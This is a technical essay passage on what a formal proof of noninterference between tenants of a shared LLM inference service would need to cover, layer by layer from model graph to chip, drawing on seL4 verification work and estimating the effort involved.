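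The guarantee also assumes that the server correctly batches requests and returns answers, that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that the software managing the KV cache outside the graph does not leak data. A user's place in the batch must not depend on anyone's data. The guarantee treats the sizes of inputs and outputs as public and does not cover timing.

The check doesn't cover rounding either, because the graph doesn't specify the order of addition. A model can therefore pass and still give the programmer different answers in different batches.

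### What a full proof would have to cover

The checker covers one layer of an inference service, but a proof of noninterference has to cover every layer that can affect what the programmer sees.

| Layer | What the proof must show |
|---|---|
| Model graph | No operation mixes data from different tenants |
| Compiled kernels | A request gets the same bits in any batch, and no thread reads another request's data |
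| Memory allocator | A request uses only its own blocks, and other tenants never leave it short of memory |
| Scheduler | The time at which a tenant's answer leaves depends only on that tenant's requests and on chance |
| Driver | The GPU can reach only the memory that each program should use |
| Firmware | Other tenants' work doesn't change a tenant's share of time or the clock speed |
| Chip | Other tenants' work doesn't change how long an operation takes |

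The **model graph** layer has the most complete tool, a checker, but it handles only models whose array sizes don't depend on the data. It also relies on other software to validate each file and work out those sizes. ONNX lists the limited formal verification of that software as a known limitation of the format.

For compiled kernels, the property to prove is batch invariance. Xin and colleagues tested Detent for it but did not prove that its kernels have it. Küchler and colleagues name compilation and deployment as the next stages to verify. A proof would have to cover details such as the size of integers, which caused the overflows in vLLM. seL4 offers a model for verifying compilation. Buckley and colleagues describe automated tools that extend seL4's correctness proof from the C code to the binary that the processor runs.

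An inference engine whose memory allocator draws blocks from one common pool cannot satisfy noninterference, but giving each partition a fixed share of memory would make a proof possible. The seL4 kernel never allocates memory for itself after it starts. Each program supplies the memory for the kernel's records about it, so dividing memory among partitions also divides those records. An inference engine could follow the same rule for its KV cache. The proof would still have to cover cancelled requests and data in transit, where SGLang had errors.

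No one can prove noninterference for the default schedulers of vLLM and SGLang, because they let one user's request delay another's, as the clerk's letter delays the programmer's question. Murray and colleagues had to add a simple scheduler that follows a fixed timetable before they could prove noninterference for seL4. Adding it took about two months of one person's work. Sun and Xiao proved their theorem about lockstep for a design, not for an engine's code.

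The software around the engine also needs a proof, since it routes requests and writes logs, but providers can have experts examine it instead. NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service for processing private data with AI. The reviewers read the source code of the server that receives requests, studied the cryptographic protocols, and checked that crash reports would not contain private data. A review like this can find errors that a proof of the engine would not cover, but it can't show that none remain.

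**Driver and firmware.** The driver is the program on the host computer that sends work to the GPU and sets up its memory access. The seL4 theorem covers only systems where direct memory access is forbidden. A proof for a system with a GPU would need an exact description of how the chip responds to each driver command and of what the IOMMU blocks.

Firmware is software that runs on the GPU's own controllers and can manage things like power and clock speed. Buckley and colleagues exclude temperature and power channels because an attacker usually has to be near the machine to use them. That reasoning is weaker for a shared GPU, where a tenant can detect changes in clock speed remotely.

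**Chip.** *Granite* (July 2026) presented the first method for building a proof about timing from a processor's digital circuits up to its instruction set, and then combining it with proofs about software. Engineers can verify one component at a time, but they must resolve every choice in the design, as Murray and colleagues had to do in seL4's specification.

Applying this to a GPU would require the circuit design, or at least a contract from the manufacturer that covers timing. A general promise of separate partitions would not be enough, because Nvidia's MIG partitions let memory barriers through. The contract would also have to cover memory controllers and the connections between processors, which the work on time protection leaves out.

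### Joining the layers and keeping the proof valid

Proofs of separate layers are useful only if they fit together, and even seL4's proofs leave a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. Sison explains that developers have proved that the code follows the abstract specification, but not that the specification matches the reference manual's description of each system call. A proof about a serving engine would need those descriptions to be correct. The hardest cases are calls that wait for another program to act, such as a call to receive a message. In July 2026, the proofs for some of these calls were almost complete.

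The amount of work is another obstacle. Murray and colleagues needed about 51 person-months for seL4's information-flow proof, which came to 27,756 lines. They built on an earlier proof that the kernel's C code was correct, which had taken around 25 person-years. Buckley and colleagues put the total at well over a million lines of proof, for a kernel that began with fewer than 9,000 lines of C.

An inference service would also have to keep its proofs up to date. Engines constantly add new models, number formats and kernels, and any of these can invalidate existing proofs. In the time-protection project, the hundreds of breakages came from recording one extra fact about memory accesses. A provider could limit this work by verifying only a small, stable core that controls scheduling, memory and the release of answers. But the proof would still have to cover the kernels that process mixed batches,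 because they handle data from multiple tenants at once.
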